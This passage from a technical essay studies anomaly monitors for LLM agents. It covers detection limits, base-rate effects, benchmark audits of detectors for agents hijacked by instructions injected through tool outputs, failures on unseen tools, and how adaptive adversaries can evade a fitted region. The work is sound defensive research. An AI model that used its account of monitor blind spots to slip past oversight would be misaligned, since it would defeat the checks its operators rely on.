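Calibration limits false alarms without assuming anything about anomalies, so it gives no assurance that the monitor will catch any. An operator who treats novelty as a sign of danger relies on an argument with four premises:

1. Harmful behaviour is rare in the training runs.
2. Behaviour that is rare in the training runs has low density in the chosen encoding.
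3. The fitted region excludes points of low density.
4. Harmless behaviour stays inside the region.

If all four held without exception, alarms would coincide with harm. In practice each can fail separately.

### Where the argument fails for the invoice agent

Suppose that when a supplier sends a reminder about an invoice the company has already paid, the invoice agent pays it again. This happens in 6% of the logged runs, and the accounts department missed it because every payment matched an email. Harm is then not rare in the training runs, and a region that holds 95% of them must accept some of the double payments, because at most 5% of the runs can fall outside it. If the double payments form a tight cluster, the region will probably include nearly all of them. The monitor might raise its first alarms when someone corrects the agent's behaviour, because a run in which the agent replies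 "already paid" would be new.

The forged-invoice run shows that a rare run doesn't always fall in a low-density region. Even if the log contains no forgeries, a detector that only counts tool calls can't distinguish this run from an ordinary one. Comparing the paid account with the register separates the two, unless the forger first persuades a clerk to change the register. In that case, the agent's internal activations may look normal too.

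A harmless new tool makes the last premise false. If the company gives the agent a currency converter, every run that uses it may fall outside the region, and the alarms will continue until the operator adds such runs to the training data.

The remaining premise concerns the fitting itself. It can fail even when the model of normal behaviour looks excellent.

### High density in the wrong places

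The best-known failures come from deep generative models, neural networks that learn to produce new examples resembling their training data. Some of them also assign a probability or density to any input. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) discusses two cases. Models trained on pictures of clothing gave higher densities to handwritten digits than to clothing, and models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher densities to house numbers than to those photographs. A detector that flagged low densities did worse than chance in both cases.

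Researchers disagree about the reason. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) point out that a high-dimensional Gaussian is densest at its centre, yet samples almost never fall there. House numbers might lie in a similar region. Their remedy is to accept only inputs from the *typical set*, where nearly all samples fall.

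Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that the models are wrong. Even infinitely many samples from the true distribution of animal and vehicle photographs should not include a house number, so the true density of house numbers under that distribution should be zero. They concede that nobody can test this assumption. They also argue that the typical set is an arbitrary choice, because other sets of the same size hold at least as much probability. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) still reports both explanations and describes likelihood as an unreliable indicator.

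A very small error can cause the failure. Suppose there are a million equally likely normal runs and 100 harmful ones that never occur in normal use. A model assigns one ten-thousandth of the probability to the harmful runs and the rest to the normal runs, divided equally within each group. Each harmful run then has a probability of 0.000001 and each normal run has 0.0000009999, so the model ranks every harmful run as more normal than every normal run.

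The operator would struggle to notice this. On held-out normal runs, this model's average log-probability is only 0.0001 below a perfect model's, and only one in 10,000 of the runs it generated would be harmful. Held-out normal data provide very little information about the density a model assigns to regions where normal data never fall.

Zhang and colleagues also respond to Le Lan and Dinh, who showed that a change of coordinates can reorder densities arbitrarily. A point outside the support has zero density in every coordinate system, so no change of coordinates can raise its density above that of a normal point. A perfect density model would therefore detect anything that normal behaviour could never produce.

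### Why no detector can promise recall

Better estimation cannot remove the problem entirely. Let $G$ be the region a detector accepts, and suppose it holds a share $1-\alpha$ of the normal distribution $P$. Now imagine harmful runs whose encodings follow the distribution

$$Q(A) = \frac{P(A \cap G)}{P(G)},$$

which is the normal distribution restricted to the accepted region. All of these runs fall inside $G$, so recall is zero. The construction works for any region of positive probability, so no detector that accepts anything normal can promise a recall above zero unless the operator rules out such distributions.

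The inequality that limited the effect of changes in normal runs on false alarms also limits recall:

$$\text{recall} \le \alpha + d(P, Q),$$

where $d$ is again the total variation distance. If the encodings of forged runs follow exactly the same distribution as those of ordinary runs, this distance is zero. Every detector with a 5% false-positive rate then catches 5% of the forgeries, however much data its designers had.

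Zhang and colleagues prove a related result for scores computed with perfect knowledge of $P$. As long as many different points can share a score, some other distribution has the same distribution of scores as $P$, so the detector does no better than chance at telling the two apart at any threshold.

For example, a monitor might record two measurements of each invoice run, the amount and the payment delay, rescaled so that each follows an independent standard bell curve. The novelty score is the distance from the centre. Suppose a fault leads the agent to pay large invoices late and small ones early. We can model this fault by taking normal runs and flipping the sign of the delay wherever the two measurements have opposite signs. Flipping a sign doesn't change the distance from the centre, so the faulty runs have the same scores as normal ones.

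Another score might catch this fault, but it would have blind spots of its own. Looking at several runs together also helps, since the impossibility result applies to judging one run at a time. In a normal run, the two measurements have the same sign half the time, so ten normal runs in a row would all show this pattern only once in 1,024 cases.

A more accurate model of normal data can catch fewer anomalies. Zhang and colleagues showed this by treating one trained image model as the true source of normal images and training a second on 40,000 of its samples. When they used each model's densities to detect photographs of celebrities as anomalies, the second model reached an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.96 for the first. The second model's errors happened to lower the density of the celebrity photographs more than that of the normal images.

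### Two boxes

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, ask which assumptions would be enough. They consider a set of possible situations, each with its own normal distribution, anomalous distribution and share of anomalies $\pi$. Detection is *learnable* if a training procedure that uses only normal examples comes as close as desired to the best available detector in every one of those situations, given enough examples. The error to minimise is

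$$R_\pi = (1-\pi) \times \text{false-positive rate} + \pi \times \text{miss rate}.$$

They prove that learning is possible only if, for every $\pi$, the smallest possible $R_\pi$ equals $1-\pi$ times the smallest possible false-positive rate plus $\pi$ times the smallest possible miss rate. This means that minimising false alarms must not conflict with minimising misses.

If normal payments are spread evenly between £0 and £1,000 and forged payments are spread evenly between £2,000 and £3,000, a detector can accept the first range and flag the second. It then raises no false alarms and misses no forgeries, so the condition holds.

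Now move the forged box to between £500 and £1,500. Half of each box lies in the shared stretch from £500 to £1,000. Accepting everything still avoids all false alarms, and flagging everything still avoids all misses, but no detector does both. If a detector flags a share $f$ of the shared stretch and handles the rest perfectly, its error is

$$R_\pi = \tfrac12\left[(1-\pi)f + \pi(1-f)\right].$$

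The best choice is to accept the whole stretch when forgeries make up less than half of all payments, and to flag it when they make up more. The smallest possible error is therefore $\tfrac12\min(\pi, 1-\pi)$, which is a quarter when $\pi$ is one half. The condition would require this error to be zero.

The log of normal payments looks the same whatever $\pi$ is, so training on it cannot find the right choice in both cases. Because forgeries are rare in practice, making the fewest errors means accepting every payment in the shared stretch and missing half of all forgeries.

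The problem can remain even when the boxes are separate. Suppose normal payments fall between £0 and £1,000 or between £2,000 and £3,000, forged ones fall in the gap, and the detector can accept only one interval. It must either accept the forged payments or reject half of the normal ones, and the better choice again depends on $\pi$. Fang and colleagues prove a general version: even if normal and anomalous data never overlap, detection is not learnable with a family of detectors of limited complexity (finite VC dimension), provided that for every point there is a detector in the family that flags it, and that there is no limit on how many points a detector can accept.

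Both problems remain when scoring by AUROC, even though it does not depend on $\pi$. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove similar impossibility results for AUROC in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*.

### Assumptions that make a guarantee possible

Fang and colleagues also show that detection is sometimes learnable. For standard fully connected neural networks, detection without overlap is learnable exactly when the encoding can take only finitely many values. A finite encoding helps because a detector can simply store every value in the log and flag all others.

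If there are $m$ possible values and $n$ independent training runs, the expected false-positive rate of this method is at most $m/(en)$, where $e \approx 2.72$. With 1,000 values, this bound is about 7% for 5,000 runs and 0.4% for 100,000. Recall is 100% if no harmful run shares an encoding with a normal one.

Another approach is to limit how concentrated the anomalies can be. Suppose no set of encodings holds more than $c$ times as much of the anomalies' probability as it does of the reference measure $\mu$, the operator's assumption about where anomalies fall. Then

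$$\text{miss rate} \le c \times \mu(G).$$

In the earlier example of payment times, the minimum-volume set covered 33% of the day. If faulty payments are at most twice as concentrated as a uniform spread, the detector misses at most 65% of them. If they can be just over three times as concentrated, the bound reaches 100%, so it no longer guarantees that the detector catches any. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is learnable under a related limit on the mixture of normal and anomalous data, if the family of detectors also contains one that makes no errors. They advise against expecting any single algorithm to work everywhere.

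### The case for learning what is safe

These limits concern the worst case, and real anomalies may be much easier to catch. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) argues this for the text that goes into and comes out of language models. It argues that a filter that learns from lists of known harms always lags behind attackers, who need only one new wording to get past it. It also argues that prompts that exploit a language model's weaknesses have to depart from ordinary language, so a model of safe text should catch even unfamiliar attacks.

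Their method, T3, converts each text into three embeddings, using three different networks. In each, it compares the new text with a reference set of safe texts through four numbers:

- *Precision* records whether the new text falls within the neighbourhood of any safe text, meaning the ball that reaches that text's $k$-th nearest safe neighbour.
- *Density* counts how many of those neighbourhoods contain it.
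- *Recall* (not the detection rate) is the share of safe texts inside the new text's own neighbourhood, whose size depends on the other texts under test.
- *Coverage* records whether that neighbourhood contains any safe text at all.

A one-class SVM or a mixture of Gaussians then learns which combinations of these twelve numbers are normal. The main tests used about 40,000 training texts. The table compares the SVM version with PolyGuard, a classifier built to recognise harmful content.

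| Benchmark | T3: AUROC | T3: false positives at 95% recall | PolyGuard: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 0.99 | 2% | 0.78 |
| HASOC (hate speech) | 0.96 | 19% | 0.79 |
| AdvBench (direct harmful requests) | 0.96 | 17% | 0.87 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.81 | 59% | 0.86 |
| MaliciousInstruct (harmful instructions) | 0.76 | 68% | 0.85 |
| XSTest (prompts near the line between safe and unsafe) | 0.58 | 88% | 0.80 |

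The results on offensive text are impressive for a detector trained without harmful examples. T3 also achieved an AUROC above 0.99 on policy violations involving code and human resources. However, the classifier ranked texts better on the last three benchmarks.

Part of T3's success may come from differences between data sets. Most of the safe texts were requests to an assistant, while many of the harmful ones were social media posts, which differ in style as well as content. A test on OR-Bench, a collection of prompts that models often refuse by mistake, partly addresses this concern. T3 still reached 0.93 when both the safe and the toxic prompts came from OR-Bench. But it had trained on 3,500 of the benchmark's safe prompts, so someone had already collected the harmless cases that look suspicious.

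Ganguly and colleagues report a failure that closely matches the invoice agent's harmful habit. They trained T3 on the preferred answers in a set of paired responses and tested whether it could detect the rejected ones. Neither T3 nor any other method did better than chance. The preferred answers themselves contained a lot of toxic text. By contrast, T3 reached an AUROC of 0.98 on harmful requests that an attack called HILL had rewritten as innocent study questions. They conclude that the method depends on a carefully chosen training set, and suggest passing borderline cases to a system that can reason about intent.

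The tests also relied on batches, because two of the four measures, recall and coverage, depend on the other texts being tested. With only precision and density, detecting 95% of unsafe texts meant raising false alarms on between 21% and 35% of safe texts on four benchmarks, compared with less than 2% when all four measures were used. A monitor that has to judge each event alone might therefore do much worse than the headline results.

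T3 was tested on text, not actions, and the argument for using it on actions is weaker. A prompt may need strange wording to get past a model's training, but an agent can pay the wrong account without taking any unusual step, and the forged email that leads to the payment can read like any other invoice.

### What a few labelled anomalies add

Even one labelled anomaly can show that an encoding is inadequate, which normal runs alone cannot do. If the company replays a known forgery and it scores like an ordinary run, no threshold will separate the two, and the operator knows to measure something else. A few bad runs can also help to choose between detectors or between layers of a model. Johnston and colleagues' results showed that this choice matters.

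Labelled anomalies also let the operator estimate recall, though not very precisely. If the monitor catches 9 of 12 forged invoices, the estimate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from 43% to 95%. If it catches all 12, the operator can be 95% confident only that it catches at least 78% of similar forgeries. These figures hold only if the 12 invoices were not used to design or tune the monitor.

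Training on known anomalies can correct specific errors. Zhang and colleagues trained an image model to give low densities to a known set of outliers, and its densities for normal images stayed high. Labels can also show where anomalies fall in the encoding. If the labels come from a random sample of live runs, they also show how common anomalies are, which affects how to classify runs in the region where normal and anomalous runs overlap. Only a better encoding can remove that overlap.

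Gains on known anomalies may not carry over to new ones. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018) notes that the diversity of outliers is hard to capture in a finite sample, and reports that existing detectors performed close to chance on realistic, high-dimensional images. Artificial outliers have the same weakness. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) found that methods trained on perturbed copies of normal images failed on some data sets.

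A guarantee based on labelled anomalies covers only incidents like them. If forgeries of the known kind make up half of all future incidents and the monitor catches at least 78% of them, overall recall is at least 39%. The 78% comes from the 12 invoices, but the company has to guess what share of future incidents will be forgeries of that kind.

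## Rare attacks, unseen tools and changing workloads

A monitor can catch most attacks and still be of little use if its false alarms far outnumber its true ones. This is more likely when attacks are rare or when the agent's work no longer resembles the work the monitor was trained on.

### How rarity lowers precision

As in the previous section, let $\pi$ be the share of runs that are anomalous, here the *prevalence* of attacks. Let $r$ be recall and $f$ the false-positive rate. Among $N$ runs, the $\pi N$ attacked ones raise $r\pi N$ alarms and the $(1-\pi)N$ normal ones raise $f(1-\pi)N$. Precision is the first number divided by the total:

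$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

One of the detectors tested in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) has a recall of 0.771 and a false-positive rate of 0.192. If 2% of runs are attacked, then in 1,000 runs the detector catches about 15.4 of the 20 attacks and wrongly flags about 188.2 of the 980 normal runs. Its precision is 15.4/203.6, or 0.076, which means about twelve false alarms for every true one. The detector's AUROC is a respectable 0.879, but AUROC does not depend on how common attacks are.

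Dividing true alarms by false ones gives a more convenient form:

$$\frac{\text{true alarms}}{\text{false alarms}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{r}{f}.$$

For half of all alarms to be true, true and false alarms must be equally common, so the false-alarm rate must be $f = r\pi/(1-\pi)$. With a prevalence $\pi$ of 0.1% and a recall $r$ of 0.8, $f$ is $0.8 \times 0.001/0.999$, or about 0.08%, which is one normal run in 1,250. A conformal threshold this strict needs about 1,250 calibration runs before it can raise any alarm, and about 125,000 for the standard deviation of the realised false-alarm rate to be a tenth of the target.

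Axelsson described this effect for computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000).

The formula can also estimate what a published precision would be at a more realistic prevalence. The variational autoencoder in Advani's experiments had a precision of 0.86, but 46% of the test runs were anomalous. Together with its recall of 0.57, these figures imply a false-positive rate of about 8%. At a prevalence of 2%, its precision would be about 0.13.

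### Eleven evaluations and a new test

Tests of agent monitors often contain many anomalies. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations, including those of Praetor, TraceAegis, Trajectory Guard and TrajAD. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test sets that also contained normal behaviour, and no evaluation varied that share. Only four evaluations reported a measure that does not depend on a threshold, such as AUROC. Six did not test on data from a second benchmark or source, and the other five did so only partially. Abbasi and colleagues found the evaluations through targeted searches, so they may have missed some.

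Abbasi and colleagues then ran the missing tests. The attacks they tested hide instructions in text that a tool returns, such as an email, to get the agent to follow them. Most of the experiments used AgentDrift, a benchmark of 12,536 synthetic runs in five domains (email, banking, web, coding and medicine).

They trained all their own detectors on runs labelled as attacked or not, and set each threshold to flag 80% of the attacks in the training data, so these are not one-class monitors. The base-rate arithmetic applies to any detector, but applying the other results to one-class monitoring is an inference.

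The detector in the worked example is a logistic regression on counts of tool calls and ten behavioural features, such as the length of the run. Its precision depended on both the prevalence of attacks and the kind of normal runs it monitored. It flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs but 39% of "hard negatives", harmless runs that are difficult to tell from attacks. At a prevalence of 2%, its precision was 0.117 if all the normal runs were ordinary and 0.039 if all were hard negatives. A company whose agent often handles odd but legitimate jobs, like the three-branch run, could therefore get several times as many false alarms as one with routine work, even with the same monitor and the same number of attacks.

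### Tools missing from the training data

Besides the rarity of attacks, anomaly detection in network security had to deal with new kinds of traffic, both harmless and hostile. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Sommer and Paxson argued that it did not fit the closed-world assumption of most machine learning, which is that the training data represent every kind of case that will arise. Agents similarly produce new kinds of behaviour whenever they get new tools.

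Abbasi and colleagues measured this with *tool coverage*, the share of test tool calls that use a tool also found in the normal training runs. To lower coverage without changing anything else, they hid the names of randomly chosen tools at test time.

| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, none known | False-positive rate, all known | False-positive rate, none known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on behaviour only | 0.830 | 0.830 | 0.284 | 0.284 |
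| Logistic regression on behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.787 | 0.192 | 0.657 |
| Recurrent network on the sequence of tools | 0.936 | 0.674 | 0.045 | 0.737 |

The recurrent network was the best of the three models and the behaviour-only model the worst when every tool was known, but the order reversed when no tool was known. The rankings changed somewhere between 78% and 48% tool coverage, so the behaviour-only model, the simplest detector, could already be the better choice for an agent with half its tools replaced.

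The cause was mostly that the models received inputs they had never seen in training. The recurrent network represents every unfamiliar tool by the same "unknown" symbol, which appeared in no training run, so the network never learned how to handle it. The logistic regression gives a run with only unfamiliar tools a count of zero for every known tool, which happens to push the score towards "attack". Replacing a random fifth of tool names with the unknown symbol during training largely fixed the problem in the recurrent network. Its AUROC with no known tools rose to 0.794, and its false-positive rate stayed between 5% and 7% at every level of coverage.

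One-class monitors have a similar weakness. The new currency converter from the previous section may push the invoice agent's harmless runs outside the normal region, depending on how the monitor encodes them. If it counts only calls to the four original tools, a run that also converts the amount has the same counts as an ordinary one, so the monitor can't detect the new tool. If the designer adds a fifth count for "any other tool", that count is zero in every training run, so a detector that measures distance in spreads would treat a single conversion as infinitely unusual. The designer can't tell from the log of normal runs which behaviour is better.

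Hiding tool names during training would stop these alarms, but only because the monitor would learn to treat unknown tools as normal. That is risky if an attacker might lead the agent to a tool it has never used.

### New domains and new benchmarks

In a harder test, Abbasi and colleagues trained on four of AgentDrift's domains and tested on the fifth, which shares no tools with the others. The logistic regression with tool counts flagged between 50% and 72% of normal runs in the left-out domain, compared with between 12% and 32% when that domain was part of its training.

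Thresholds also failed for a detector that can represent unfamiliar tools because it reads an embedding of each step's text. It still ranked runs well in every held-out domain, with AUROCs between 0.90 and 0.96. But its false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to about 5% in medicine and coding and 11% on the web, while in banking it caught only 35% of attacks. All the scores in a domain can shift together, which preserves their order but leaves the threshold too low or too high.

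Resetting the threshold on 200 unlabelled runs from the new domain, to restore the old alert rate, reduced the logistic regression's average false-positive rate only to between 22% and 31%. The operator of a one-class detector can do better by recalibrating on runs known to be normal, because the guarantee on false alarms then applies again, provided future runs are exchangeable with those runs. But someone has to verify the runs first, and even a correct threshold does not improve a detector's poor ranking of runs.

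Rankings did fail when Abbasi and colleagues tested their detectors on AgentDojo, a benchmark with recorded runs of five language models. After filtering, 2,294 runs with a successful attack and 392 runs without an attack remained. All five detectors trained on AgentDrift had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than chance. The logistic regression with tool counts flagged 22% of the runs in each group. The same kinds of detector had AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo tasks, so the attacks were detectable.

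High scores may not have carried over because a detector can do very well on AgentDrift or AgentDojo by learning how the benchmark's designers generated the data. The simplest content detector, which uses only word frequencies, had an AUROC of 0.999 on AgentDrift. One of its strongest clues was the token "2026", which appeared in 74% of ordinary harmless training runs and 5% of attacked ones. On AgentDojo, five fixed phrases appeared in 99.6% of the successful attacks and in none of the runs without an attack.

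AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, was the only system that transferred. It prompts a language model to judge whether each action pursues a goal the user did not set. It was trained on neither benchmark, and it reached an AUROC of 0.93 on AgentDojo with either of two language models. However, it raised many false alarms. With Llama 3.3, it flagged 90% of the successful attacks and 17% of the harmless runs, which gives a precision of 0.096 at a prevalence of 2%. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, precision was 0.32 on AgentDojo but only 0.054 on AgentDrift. Meta had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo, so the results there may be optimistic.

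AgentDojo's normal runs would also be unfamiliar to a one-class detector fitted to AgentDrift's normal runs, so it would probably flag most of them. Fernandez Arias and colleagues provide direct evidence of this problem, since their one-class detectors did no better than chance in an environment they were not trained in.

The study covers only one pair of benchmarks, in one direction. The two differ in their tools, their attacks and their definition of a successful attack, so the study cannot show which difference matters most. AgentDrift's domains share no tools, which makes the held-out test unusually severe. When Abbasi and colleagues tried a similar test within AgentDojo, the ranking of the two logistic regressions did not consistently reverse.

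### Splitting the data by task

Even within one benchmark, the way researchers split the data can inflate results. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained classifiers on 605 normal and 3,797 attacked sessions covering 80 tasks. A random split puts sessions from the same task in both the training and test data, while a task-disjoint split keeps all of a task's sessions together. The table gives the AUROC of the same neural network under each split.

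| Information used | Random split | Task-disjoint split |
|---|---|---|
| Tool names, a number computed from the arguments, and response length | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Embeddings of arguments and responses | 0.992 | 0.891 |

Zavrak attributes the gap to memorisation. Different tasks use different tools, so a classifier can recognise the task and predict its usual label. This fails on a new task.

The size of the effect depends on the benchmark. On AgentDrift, where all the tasks in a domain share the same tools, Abbasi and colleagues found that a classifier using only tool counts did as well on unseen tasks (0.788) as on familiar ones (0.777). Zavrak's classifiers also learned from labelled attacks. All the attacks targeted a single language model, while the normal sessions came from eight, so part of the score may reflect differences in writing style between the models.

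Splitting the data at random can lead an operator to underestimate a one-class monitor's false-alarm rate. If the company divides its 5,000 invoice runs this way, nearly every supplier will appear in both the training and the calibration data, so the calibrated rate will describe invoices from known suppliers. To estimate the rate for new suppliers, the company has to hold out all the runs for some suppliers. Neither split is always better. If 95% of future invoices will come from existing suppliers, the random split gives the better estimate of the total number of alarms, while the split by supplier shows that many of them will be on invoices from new suppliers.

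Zavrak also measured recall by type of attack. The classifier caught 87% of attacks that altered both a tool's inputs and its outputs, but only 37% of those that altered just the inputs, for instance by substituting a file path. The 37% figure comes from 57 sessions and one training run, but the forged-invoice run also gives reason to expect low recall on these attacks, because replacing one value barely changes an embedding.

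### Agents with no history

A new agent is an extreme case of low coverage. Set-membership detectors store the tools or moves in the log and flag anything else. If the log comes from other agents, most of what a new agent does may be missing from it. The detector then keeps flagging the new agent's harmless runs, a problem known as the *cold start*.

According to the documentation of *agentnorm*, an open-source library for monitoring agents, the developer fitted five detectors to one group of agents and applied them to an agent outside that group. The detectors raised an alarm on 100% of that agent's harmless runs. The developer's figure has not been independently reviewed, and the tests on real traffic cover one deployment and only tens of runs, so the result illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how common it is.

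The detector for unfamiliar tools flagged every run, and the one for the number of calls flagged 54%. The other three, which checked the amount of data returned, the order of calls and whether the agent accessed another customer's data, flagged none.

The developer's remedy depends on the measurement. Agents are comparable in the amount of data they return, so the library uses the other agents' normal range until the new agent has its own record. It switches the detector off for measurements that are not comparable, such as the number of calls in a run, which may be forty for a reporting agent and three for a triage agent. Checks based on entitlement need no history, so the invoice monitor could likewise compare the paid account with the register on its first day.

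False alarms on the unseen agent fell to zero, but the remedy also made the library miss anomalies in agents it had no history for. In a synthetic test, the developer inserted extra or repeated calls into harmless runs. The library caught at least 98% of these anomalies when it had a history for the agent, and none in 1,000 runs when it did not.

Cold starts can recur often, because a new prompt, model or set of tools can change an agent's behaviour as much as replacing the agent would. Suppose an agent does 20 runs a day and gets a new version every Monday. Collecting the 99 calibration runs needed for a 1% false-positive rate would take five days, so the monitor would be calibrated for only two days of each week, even if the detector never needed refitting.

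An agent's workload can change even when the agent itself doesn't. In the earlier example, purchases from Japan raised the false-positive rate from 1% to about 4%. With a recall of 0.8 and a prevalence of 2%, precision would fall from 62% to 29%, even though neither the attacks nor the share the monitor catches has changed. The obvious response is to add the new runs to the training data, but this is safe only if no attacker has influenced them.

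### Statistical screening followed by a language model

Many companies are still working out what normal behaviour looks like for their agents. *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey by Abnormal AI, a security vendor, in which nearly half of respondents said their organisations were not at all effective at establishing and maintaining a baseline for agents. About two in five said their organisations were very or extremely effective at it.

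Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a three-layer service for monitoring agents. The first layer uses statistical and lightweight machine-learning models to pick out unusual sessions from an agent's logs. The second reasons about those sessions and gives a verdict with a plain-language explanation. The third examines individual tool calls and their parameters. The analysis runs outside the agent's workflow, so it adds no delay, but it also cannot hold back a payment until the analysis is finished.

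*Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an inventory agent whose user asks to see 100 items at a time. The agent calls the same tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. No call fails and the agent breaks no explicit policy, but the pattern is unusual. A statistical model can detect the repetition, but deciding whether it is a thorough answer or data theft requires some understanding of the request.

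The service was in private preview in September 2026, with access by request form. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* announce no wider release between August and 23 November 2026, but they don't mention the service, so they are weak evidence of its current status. Google's overview gives no recall or false-positive rate and doesn't specify whether the first layer learns only from normal runs. The service is therefore an example of two-stage screening rather than evidence for one-class detection.

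The benefit of a second stage follows from the formula for true and false alarms. Let $r_1$ and $f_1$ be the recall and false-positive rate of the first stage, and $r_2$ and $f_2$ those of the second. If the two stages make independent errors on attacked runs, and also on normal ones, both rates multiply:

$$\frac{\text{true alarms}}{\text{false alarms}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{r_1}{f_1} \times \frac{r_2}{f_2}.$$

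A language model could review the runs flagged by the logistic regression from the start of this section. At a prevalence of 2%, the logistic regression flags 204 of every 1,000 runs. If the language model catches 90% of the attacks among them and wrongly flags 5% of the normal runs, about 14 true alarms and 9 false ones remain. Precision rises from 0.076 to 0.60, but recall falls from 0.77 to 0.69, because the language model can dismiss a real attack but cannot recover one that the logistic regression missed.

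Using two stages also makes very low false-positive rates easier to reach. The 0.08% needed in the earlier example could come from a first stage that flags 2% of normal runs and a second that wrongly confirms 4% of those. Each stage would need a recall of about 0.9 to keep overall recall at 0.8.

Independence is a strong assumption, because the same unusual but normal runs may trigger both stages. In the worst case, the first stage passes on every normal run that the language model would wrongly flag. The second stage then still raises false alarms on 5% of all normal runs, or 49 in every 1,000 runs, and precision is only 0.22. The stages can also complement each other, since a language model may easily clear some runs that the first stage flags, such as the three-branch run.

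An operator can avoid the assumption by testing the language model only on runs that the first stage has flagged. The formula holds exactly when $r_2$ and $f_2$ are measured on those runs. However, $r_2$ will usually be less certain than $f_2$, because flagged normal runs are easy to collect and flagged attacks are not.

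## Adversarial inputs near the boundary

The recall figures in the previous section come from attacks designed without regard to the monitor. Abbasi and colleagues assume an attacker who has no access to the detector and does not adapt to it. An attacker who does adapt is attempting *evasion*, which means shaping an input so that a fixed detector accepts it. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations, and only Dang's tested such attackers.

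A claim about evasion needs a *threat model*, a statement of what the adversary controls, knows and must achieve. The forger in the invoice example controls the text of an email. He may know from past correspondence how the company pays its bills, but probably not what the monitor measures or where its threshold is. To succeed, he must get the money into an account he can draw on. This matters because a forged email that leads to an ordinary payment to Harlow Paper's real account earns him nothing, even though it gets past the monitor.

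Let $R$ be the set of runs the adversary can bring about, $H$ the set of runs that achieve his goal, and $G$ the set of runs whose encodings the detector accepts. Evasion is possible exactly when some run belongs to all three:

$$R \cap H \cap G \neq \varnothing.$$

A stricter threshold shrinks $G$. Limits on what outsiders can write into the agent's inputs shrink $R$, and limits on what the agent may do, such as a cap on payments, shrink $H$.

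The earlier proof that no detector can guarantee recall uses a hypothetical case in which all harmful runs fall inside the accepted region. The proof gives no reason to expect such runs in practice, but an adaptive adversary tries to produce them.

### Empty space inside the region

A fitted region almost always contains places where normal runs never fall. Suppose the invoice agent's log now includes emails with one to ten invoices, and the agent always makes one look-up and one payment per invoice. A detector that checks each count against its own range accepts 100 combinations of look-ups and payments, of which only the ten with equal counts are normal. It accepts a run with three look-ups and ten payments, although the agent has never made one like it. If the detector also counts attachments, and there is always one per invoice, it accepts 1,000 combinations, of which still only ten are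 normal.

A one-class SVM can follow the diagonal more closely than a box can, but a region fitted to a finite log still has to extend a little beyond the data. This margin adds proportionally more volume as the number of measurements grows. If normal runs fill a box and the fitted box extends past it by 5% of its length at each end of every measurement, the fitted box has $1.1^D$ times the volume for $D$ measurements. Normal runs then occupy 83% of the fitted box with two measurements, 39% with ten and less than 0.01% with a hundred.

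The volume of the empty space doesn't measure how dangerous it is, because much of it may correspond to encodings that no run could produce, or to runs that would do no harm. But the operator can't use held-out normal runs to find out how much of it is dangerous, because they don't fall there.

### A certificate for the one-class SVM

A *certificate* is a guarantee that an adversary cannot make the detector accept a flagged run by moving it a given distance or less. For a one-class SVM with a Gaussian kernel, a short calculation gives such a distance.

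The detector accepts a point $x$ when $f(x) = \langle w, \Phi(x)\rangle \ge \rho$. Suppose it rejects $x$ by a margin $m = \rho - f(x)$, and the adversary moves the point a distance $d$ to $x'$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the change in $f$:

$$f(x') - f(x) = \langle w,\, \Phi(x') - \Phi(x)\rangle \le \|w\|\,\|\Phi(x') - \Phi(x)\|.$$

The distance on the right depends only on the kernel. Every point has a similarity of 1 to itself, so

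$$\|\Phi(x') - \Phi(x)\|^2 = 2 - 2k(x, x') = 2 - 2\exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The detector therefore still rejects the moved point whenever

$$\|w\|\sqrt{2 - 2\exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)} < m.$$

Solving for $d$ gives the certified distance:

$$d < \sigma\sqrt{-2\ln\left(1 - \frac{m^2}{2\|w\|^2}\right)}.$$

For example, take $\|w\| = 0.6$, $m = 0.3$ and width $\sigma = 1$. (Many software packages write $1/(2\sigma^2)$ as $\gamma$, which is 0.5 here.) The fraction is then 0.125, and the detector rejects every point within about 0.52 of the original. This holds regardless of how the adversary searches or how much he knows about the detector.

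The certificate can greatly understate the distance to the nearest accepted point. In the example of five payment delays, the SVM with a width of 2.5 days has $\|w\| \approx 0.66$ and accepts delays of 0 to 3 days. It rejects a delay of 5 days by a margin of 0.14, so the certified distance is about 0.54 days, while the nearest accepted delay is 2 days away. The bound is loose because the inequality allows for a shift that moves the point straight along $w$ in the feature space, which the kernel rarely permits. With one measurement, the operator can search for the nearest accepted value directly, but that search can be hard with hundreds of measurements, so the bound is more useful there.

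A run just outside the boundary has almost no margin, so its certificate covers almost nothing. To protect every rejected run against shifts of up to $d$, the operator has to raise the cut-off on $f$ by the left-hand side of the inequality above. (The generalisation bound for false alarms covered only a region slightly larger than the fitted one. This guarantee requires a slightly smaller one.)

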